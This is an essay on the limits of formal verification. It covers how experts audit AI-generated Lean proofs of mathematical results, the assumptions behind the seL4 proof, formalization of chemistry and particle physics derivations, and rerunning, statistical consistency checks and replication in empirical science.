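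People do need to check the other definitions in the statement. For example, Kallel and El Louadi point out that OpenAI's version of property (T) covers only spaces in the same universe, or layer of types, as the group. They leave an expert to decide whether this matters. It should be harmless for countable groups. If an action on a very large space violated property (T), so would the same action on a part of that space generated by countably many vectors, and every universe contains a copy of any space that small.

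Connes's conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction turns out to be flawed. Zhou found a different counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another counterexample, an explicit pair of groups. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed error in a main result. But only one assessment dealt with the Connes chapter, and Sienicki and Sienicki had helped to organize the reviews.

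OpenAI also proved the stronger result that infinitely many different groups with both properties can share one algebra. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, notes that this answers a question Sorin Popa asked in 2013. Zhou's pair doesn't answer that question, so anyone who relies on the answer still has to rely on OpenAI's proof and its definitions.

### Claims, audits and expert hours

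Kallel and El Louadi think these two results had different fates because human experts digested the first and nobody was assigned to read the second. They measured the Lean proofs of the ten August results at 20.6 megabytes, but OpenAI had put the statements in twelve separate files totaling 55.6 kilobytes, 1/379 as much. The Connes statement has 223 lines. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also counts twelve statements, against 249 pages of written mathematics. It reports that OpenAI's records list the statements as "agent-reviewed" and show no check by a human expert.

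The files are short but not easy to read, because they contain 218 definitions of their own. The file on spherical codes has 60. The file on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and NP. A reader has to compare each of these with the standard notion. The statement about Connes's conjecture has 22, and Kallel and El Louadi think that only someone who both knows von Neumann algebras and reads Lean fluently could audit it.

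In Kallel and El Louadi's general argument, g is the cost of producing one certified claim, a is the number of hours an expert needs to audit its statement, and H is the number of expert hours available in a field per month. An AI company with a monthly budget of B can produce up to B/g claims a month, and experts can audit up to H/a. Kallel and El Louadi expect g to fall towards zero while a and H stay about the same, so that unaudited claims pile up.

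OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on computation for each August problem. At that rate, $1 million would pay for more than 500 claims. If the experts in a field could together spare 200 hours a month and each audit took 20 hours, they could audit ten claims a month.

The $2,000 figure probably understates g. OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had tried and failed to solve, and if nine in ten attempts failed, the true cost per result would be up to $20,000. Harder problems cost far more. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost of its Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work. But these costs are falling, and even at $20,000 per claim, $1 million would buy 50 claims, five times as many as the experts in this example could audit.

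Kallel and El Louadi also point out that someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and will usually notice if the theorem isn't about what its author intended. When a kernel checks the proof instead, nobody notices this in passing, so someone has to check for it deliberately.

### Whether an audit can get cheaper

If the regress argument is right, an audit must always end in human judgement. But several developments in 2026 suggest that this judgement will take less time.

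The largest saving would come from shared definitions. Suppose that the definitions in a field take D hours to check, that m results use them, and that each statement then takes s more hours. The average audit takes

a = s + D/m

hours. With D = 40 and s = 1, a single result costs 41 hours, but twenty results that share the definitions cost three hours each. OpenAI's August files had to pay most of D again for every result. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, which is hard to square with their claim that nothing drives a down.

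Mathlib's review queue limits how fast people can add definitions. Tau Ceti, the library that Axiom used for the classification of finite simple groups, is designed to avoid this limit by having AI systems write everything while people direct the work and review the plans. That speeds up the writing, but somebody still has to check the definitions.

A reader who cares only about the final theorem in a chain of formal results can audit just its statement and the definitions it uses, even if its proof relies on 50 earlier papers. If a result in one of those papers is weaker than its name suggests, a later proof that needs the stronger version won't compile. In an informal chain, a misstated result in any of the 50 papers may invalidate the final theorem.

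The number of auditors can also grow. Taylor says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently whether AI had formalized his papers correctly, though he describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. More than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers in Lean. Authors have an advantage over outside auditors because they already know what their theorems are supposed to say. Ten hours of classes might be enough for someone who works on von Neumann algebras to audit a statement about them, but wouldn't prepare Taylor to do so.

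AI can also help people understand the proofs. In October OpenAI proved that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function, and number theorists had tried to rule them out for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians began posting simpler versions within weeks. Ben Green obtained a particularly elegant one by talking to an OpenAI model, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally asks a model to explain the main idea of an AI paper rather than reading it directly. He then fills in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

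Some results take little expertise to check. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial transformation can be undone. He posted it on social media, and several mathematicians verified it independently. A counterexample to this conjecture is a list of polynomials, so people can test it by calculation.

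The August results also got more attention than the Connes dispute suggests. One of them was the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recounts that colleagues emailed him about it at once because a crucial step used his work with Gábor Kun. He explained the ideas publicly within days, then wrote a paper with Kun that builds on them. So experts do examine results that interest them. Kallel and El Louadi's comparison rests on only one of the ten August results.

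But experts' time depends on goodwill. Thom objected that OpenAI's announcement described a decade with "no progress" even though its proof relied on his 2019 paper, and the company changed the wording. He had also discussed the relevant techniques with ChatGPT for months, and he wasn't satisfied with OpenAI's assurance that those conversations hadn't contributed to the proof. If specialists start to feel that AI companies are using their unpublished ideas, H could shrink.

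Kallel and El Louadi are therefore wrong to treat a as fixed, although they expect more mathematicians to learn Lean over the coming decades. Their conclusion could still hold for some years in small fields, because g seems to be falling faster than a. Even then, a backlog may do little harm, since mathematicians already ignored most published theorems in the 1970s and an unaudited statement can't mislead anyone until it is used.

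### OpenAI's papers of October 2026

The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October are the largest test so far. Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% of them came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. Later in the post he refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem belongs to a different one. The first figure may include papers with any Lean code, and the second only theorems with usable files.

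For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4. On Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer pointed to a paper on the homotopy hypothesis that may be another case. A complete formal proof would be especially welcome there, because Voevodsky and Kapranov's 1989 paper on the same subject was mistaken.

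OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalizations were finished. After subtracting the 38, between 250 and 290 papers, or 35% to 40% of the release, have a formal version of their main theorem. For the rest, readers have only the written argument.

All three retracted papers were in the group without Lean code. That is less than 1% of roughly 400 papers, far below the third of papers in which Bergman found errors. But Bergman read closely, whereas these papers had been public for about six weeks and few people can have read many of them.

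Even people who collect the results are still working out what follows from them. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the October release, points out that one paper's result about algebras built from free groups would refute a conjecture of Connes and Dimitri Shlyakhtenko, which the paper doesn't discuss. Formal checking doesn't show which open questions a theorem answers, because the kernel only checks the proof.

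### Labels, named reviewers and registries

Kallel and El Louadi propose that published claims carry one of four levels of assurance:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. A kernel has checked it, and the statements are in separate files for people to audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. An expert has also argued in print that the formal statement matches the informal one.

They put the August results at level 2 and say that the unit distance result in effect reached level 4. But that result had no formal proof when the five mathematicians vouched for it, so it didn't meet the condition for level 1. Human understanding and machine checking don't fit on a single scale. Another August result, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, has a complete Lean proof, yet one of the reviewers whose reports Sienicki and Sienicki collected asked for major revisions because parts of the written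 proof were too compressed to check. Separate labels for human understanding and machine checking would describe such a case better. Each label should also apply to a particular theorem, because a paper marked "kernel-checked" could otherwise be one of the 38.

The disclosure proposal would require little of companies. Each release would report how many problems the company attempted, how much it spent (including on failures), who reviewed the statements, and which definitions don't come from a shared library. A program can extract those definitions.

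They also want journals to require a named person to certify each formal statement, and to credit and if possible pay that person. Payment could increase H, since experts now do this work unpaid. A name gives readers somebody to question, but a named reviewer can still be wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki once objected to a proof about quantum games in the August collection, then withdrew the objection. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF, which changed a probability of failure into a probability of success.

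The most promising idea is to write the formal statements before anyone has a proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, suggested that the Lean community publish challenge files for many open problems, using only Mathlib's definitions where possible. Anyone who claimed a solution could then use Comparator to check it against the file. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard already works this way, mostly for theorems with known proofs. People review each new problem, and Comparator then checks submitted solutions automatically.

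Volunteers quickly confirmed Alpöge's proof, which shows the advantage of reviewing a formal statement before anyone proves it. If a reviewed formal statement of Connes's conjecture had existed, OpenAI could have proved its negation without writing 22 definitions of its own, and Zhou and Anthropic could have used the same file for their counterexamples. Experts would have audited one statement instead of three, and they could have done so without time pressure, before they knew whose proof would depend on it.

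Writing these statements takes a lot of work. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Joseph Myers noted that Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relied on over 4,000 lines of supporting code not yet in Mathlib. Timothy Chow added that a registry suits famous conjectures much better than a lemma in a preprint, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that the formal and written versions agree.

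Unanticipated results are a problem for the same reason. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers a single counterexample, while the six accompanying papers claim infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and a registry could have had that statement ready years ago. Somebody would have to write a new formal statement for the infinite family or read the papers.

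## What formal checking can establish in empirical science

A formal statement about spheres has to match what mathematicians mean by a sphere, but one about a gas or a computer also has to match the actual gas or computer, and no proof can settle whether it does. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this in the late 1980s, when they debated whether anyone could prove that a program works.

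### Fetzer's argument about programs

The philosopher James Fetzer started the argument with *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are abstract, from programs, which run on machines and cause things to happen. People can prove that a sorting method always leaves a list in order, but whether a particular computer will sort a particular list also depends on its circuits, memory and power supply, which people can learn about only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". His objection applies even to proofs that people have read, unlike the earlier complaint by De Millo and colleagues that nobody would read them.

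One of Fetzer's targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Barwise (1989), quoted this without Hoare's words "in any given environment", and a reader complained about the omission. Barwise answered that the words were ambiguous. He agreed with Fetzer that the proof is impossible if "environment" means the actual surroundings of a physical computer. He thought it possible if the word means a mathematical description of those surroundings, but then the proof is only as useful as the description is accurate.

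Other replies were angrier. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer denied having called verification useless. He said he had argued against pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a machine will do.

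William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young tried to narrow the gap instead. An AND gate is a circuit that should output 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1. Physical gates sometimes fail to do this, but so rarely that Bevier and his colleagues thought the difference unimportant. They regarded verification as a physical science meant to make accurate predictions. Barwise largely agreed. He thought that Fetzer had described a limit of all applied mathematics, and that models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work, but he worried more about models of the users.

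In a draft titled *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification is that the program clears an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. People can prove this from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another specification is that the airplanes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of airplanes that aren't using the system. McCarthy allowed that someone could prove this too, within a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes, but the result would hold for real airplanes only if the theory were right.

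Fetzer was right that a proof gives no guarantee, but it can still be very useful, as his critics argued. Its usefulness depends on how often the unproved parts go wrong.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The operating-system core seL4, which has had a formal proof since 2009, provides good evidence of what formal checking can establish. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by its developers, lists what could still go wrong.

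| What the developers assume | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct | A mistake in the instructions that enter or leave seL4 |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | seL4 starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes the memory |
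| Other devices don't misuse direct access to memory | A device overwrites seL4 itself |
| The model includes every way for information to leak | A program infers a secret from how long something takes |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret, and the developers know it is false, because their model leaves out timing. For virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data, the proof relies on a handwritten list of conditions, and the developers tell readers "you have to trust us" that the list is complete.

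Some assumptions can be removed with enough work. When Klein, Andronick and colleagues first described the proof in *seL4*, they had to assume that the compiler was correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiler's output matches the source code. But the developers expect that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people will have to test them by other means.

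According to seL4, nobody has found a case in more than 15 years of testing and use where the verified code, about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proof leaves out, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own account, but it supports both sides of the old dispute, because no known defect contradicts the proof and the defects that people did find were where Fetzer said they would be.

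The developers still test the verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted, which is the problem of fidelity again.

### Three links in a scientific argument

A scientific argument from a theory to a claim about the world depends on three things. Someone has to derive a prediction from a model, the model has to fit the part of the world it describes, and the measurements used to test it have to be right.

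Suppose somebody drops a ball from 20 metres. If it falls with constant acceleration g, it covers a distance of gt²/2 in time t and lands after about 2.02 seconds. The derivation is equally valid for a feather, but a feather takes longer because of air resistance, which the model ignores. If the timer starts a fifth of a second late, it shows about 1.8 seconds for the ball, so a correct prediction appears wrong.

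Formal checking can verify only the derivation in an empirical argument. Measurement is also hard to separate from theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed that experimenters have in mind two representations of an instrument, the physical object and an idealized version that they use in their reasoning. For example, a proof checker's kernel can check calculations about an ideal thermometer, but that doesn't show whether the real one is broken.

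To see what a perfect derivation is worth, suppose that a derivation is 95% likely to be right and its model is 70% likely to be adequate, independently of each other. The chance that both hold is

0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%.

A formal proof of the derivation raises this only to 70%. Improving the model from 70% to 80% would do more, raising it to 76%. If the measurements are also only 90% likely to be right, the total is about 60%, and a formal proof raises it to 63%. (These are the chances that the argument is sound. Its conclusion could be true even if the argument isn't.)

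A formal proof adds much more confidence when a long derivation starts from a well-tested model. If the model is 99% likely to be adequate but the derivation is only 60% likely to be right, a formal proof raises the chance that both hold from 59% to 99%. Much of theoretical physics is closer to this case, since physicists often spend years working out the consequences of equations they already trust.

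A checked derivation also helps when a prediction fails. In the example with 95% and 70%, the argument is broken 33.5% of the time, and about 15% of broken arguments contain a faulty derivation. Once a kernel has accepted the derivation, people who get a contradictory result can rule out a faulty derivation and look for the problem in the model or the measurements.

Conclusions proved from a model can also be badly wrong when the model is only approximately true. Barwise thought that nearly true assumptions lead to nearly true conclusions if the world is "continuous enough", which it sometimes isn't. For example, if a system doubles any small difference every day, an error of one part in a billion in the starting value becomes as large as the value itself in 30 days. A proof that assumes the exact starting value doesn't show how errors grow, so that requires a separate theorem.

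### Chemistry and physics in Lean

Several groups have put scientific derivations into Lean. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, began with Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Molecules land on free sites at a rate proportional to the pressure p and to the number of free sites, and they leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites. When the two rates are equal, the occupied share of the surface is

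Kp/(1 + Kp),

where K is the ratio of the two rate constants. With K = 2 and p = 1, for example, two thirds of the sites are occupied. The algebra is easy, but Lean required the chemists to state that certain quantities are not zero before they could divide by them. Printed derivations usually leave this out.

They ran into a subtler problem when they proved the equations for motion under constant acceleration, including the one for the falling ball. They first tried to define a constant quantity as one whose rate of change is zero. Where no rate of change exists, Lean returns the junk value 0, so a quantity that suddenly jumps from 0 to 1 would have counted as constant. To rule this out, they added the condition that the motion is smooth.

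In the printed version of their Langmuir derivation, a typo dropped the subscript from the symbol for all the sites, turning it into the symbol for the free sites. Neither they nor the referees noticed, and a reader of the preprint pointed it out. Lean would have caught the error at once, but nobody had run the printed equations through it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has the same weakness on a larger scale.

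Bobbin and colleagues also formalized the 1938 theory known as BET, after its three authors, in which gas molecules pile up in many layers. The original paper argues that the pressure at which the gas condenses determines one of the theory's constants. Bobbin and colleagues had trouble turning that argument into a proof, so they made its conclusion an explicit assumption. One of them described the finished proof to an experimentalist, who replied, "but BET isn't accurate." Researchers have known for years that the theory fits many experiments badly. Bobbin and colleagues accept this and write that their verification "does not extend to the external world".

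Physicists now have a shared library called Physlib. It grew out of HepLean, a project that Tooby-Smith (2024) started for high energy physics, partly to make it easier to review papers for mathematical correctness. Contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do in papers, and prove what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms.

In 2026 this work exposed a false theorem in a widely cited 2006 paper by Markos Maniatis and three colleagues. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, wanted to formalize some standard results about a popular particle physics model with two Higgs fields instead of one. He started from the 2006 paper because it was mathematical and seemed likely to be correct.

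The theorem was about when the model's potential, the energy it assigns to each pair of field values, is stable. Stable means that there is one number that the energy never falls below. The potential can be written as

R·J₂ + R²·J₄,

where R is the overall size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on their direction, given by three numbers k₁, k₂ and k₃ whose squares add up to at most 1. The argument in the 2006 paper was that the potential is stable if and only if, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

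This is the right condition for any single direction. If J₄ is positive, the R² term eventually dominates, so the energy in that direction has a lowest value. When J₂ is negative, that value is −J₂²/(4J₄). But there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values may have no common lower bound. Tooby-Smith found a potential, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², that meets the condition in every direction but has no such bound. To see why, we can set k₁ = cos θ, k₂ = −sin θ and k₃ = 0, and let the angle θ (in radians) shrink toward zero.

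| θ | Lowest energy in that direction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about −100 |
| 0.01 | about −10,000 |
| 0.001 | about −1,000,000 |

The energy is always 0 at θ = 0, so nothing seems wrong there, but nearby directions reach arbitrarily low energies. The error in the 2006 argument was confusing "every direction has a lowest energy" with "there is a single lowest energy for all directions". The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture involved the same difference in the order of quantifiers, but the weaker version was enough in that case.

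Tooby-Smith believes this is the first serious error found in a physics paper through formalization. It had gone unnoticed for twenty years, but he doesn't expect it to have done much damage. It affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the J₄ part, for which the paper's conclusions hold.

He also points out that this was one of the first physics research papers anyone tried to formalize, and that nobody chose it in the hope of finding a mistake. He takes this as a worrying sign about the rest of the literature. The error is a reason to check more papers, but it is weak evidence of how many have errors. If, for instance, this was one of five papers people tried to formalize, and the only one found to have a serious error, the true share of papers with serious errors could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

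Lean can now confirm which of these potentials are stable. Whether nature has a second Higgs field is a question for experiments.

### Rerunning, recalculating and replicating

Most empirical papers contain few derivations, so the errors that matter are usually elsewhere. Scientists have three kinds of check that do part of what a proof checker does.

The empirical check most similar to formal verification is to rerun a paper's code on its original data and see whether it produces the published numbers. In 2022, Ana Trisovic and colleagues reported running more than 9,000 files of R code that researchers had deposited in an archive at Harvard. 74% stopped with an error, or 56% after an automatic clean-up. Results are better where journals insist on usable files. In 2024, a team led by Abel Brodeur reported that it could fully reproduce more than 85% of the results in 110 papers from leading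 economics and political science journals.

But the same team found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, not counting trivial ones such as missing software packages. Unlike a kernel, which rejects a wrong step, a rerun repeats it, so a script that mixes up the treated and untreated patients will give the same wrong answer every time. Rerunning exposes missing files, miscopied numbers and unpublished steps. It can't show that the analysis was sensible or the data genuine.

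Other programs check whether the statistics in a paper are consistent with each other. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and people can calculate it from other numbers papers normally report. For example, a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036, so a paper that reports 0.01 contains an error. A program called statcheck does this check automatically. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran it on psychology papers from 1985 to 2013 and reported in 2016 that half of those with usable statistics had at least one inconsistent p-value. In one in eight, the error may have changed whether a result counted as significant. In 2024 Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts reported that such errors had fallen more steeply at two journals that used statcheck during peer review than at two similar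 journals that didn't.

An even simpler test checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible. These checks are as mechanical as a kernel's, and they sometimes expose invented data. But they don't catch invented data if the calculations are correct, or an honest researcher's use of the wrong statistical test.

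Replication means doing the study again and, unlike the other two checks, collecting new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its replications of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. In 2025 a network of Brazilian laboratories reported on 47 biomedical experiments. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on the criterion.

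Replicating an experiment is less conclusive than checking a proof with a kernel. Suppose that half of the effects people test are real, and that replications detect 80% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 2.5% of the others. A successful replication then raises the chance that an effect is real from 50% to 97%, while a failed one lowers it to 17%. So a single failure doesn't refute a finding or show why the two results differ. The original result may have been a fluke, the replication may have missed a real effect by chance, or the conditions may have differed in a way that matters. A success can also be misleading if both laboratories used the same faulty method.

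None of these checks would have found the error in the 2006 physics paper. It had no data to rerun or experiment to repeat.

### Whether science should aim at proof

Tooby-Smith thinks formal verification should become the gold standard for physics papers. His own case is a good argument for it, at least for papers that contain theorems. Physicists had relied on a false result for the same sort of reasons that people kept accepting Voevodsky's false lemma. Formalizing a derivation also forces people to write down every premise. Experimenters then know exactly what they are testing, and if a prediction fails, at least one of those premises is false or the measurement is wrong.

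The case against formal checking in empirical science is that people may assume a conclusion is true because a computer has checked its derivation. A headline saying that a computer had verified a theory of gases on surfaces would be literally true of BET, but an engineer who trusted it could get badly wrong answers. Fetzer had the same worry about programs. Scientists might also spend their effort on the part of an argument that a computer can check, even when that part was already the most reliable.

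Proof is also a poor description of what makes a theory good. A mathematical argument with a false premise does not prove its conclusion, but BET has been useful for decades despite its false premises because chemists know roughly when it works. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, predicts the electron's magnetism correctly to about one part in a trillion. Physicists made that prediction, one of the most accurate in science, without a rigorous construction of the theory.

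Proof is the right ideal for derivations but not for science as a whole. The risk of false certainty comes mostly from calling a result "verified" without saying what was verified. Physicists and chemists could do as seL4's developers do and publish a list of assumptions next to the proof, with the evidence for each. Experimentalists already know that some of BET's assumptions are false, and the list for BET would start with those.
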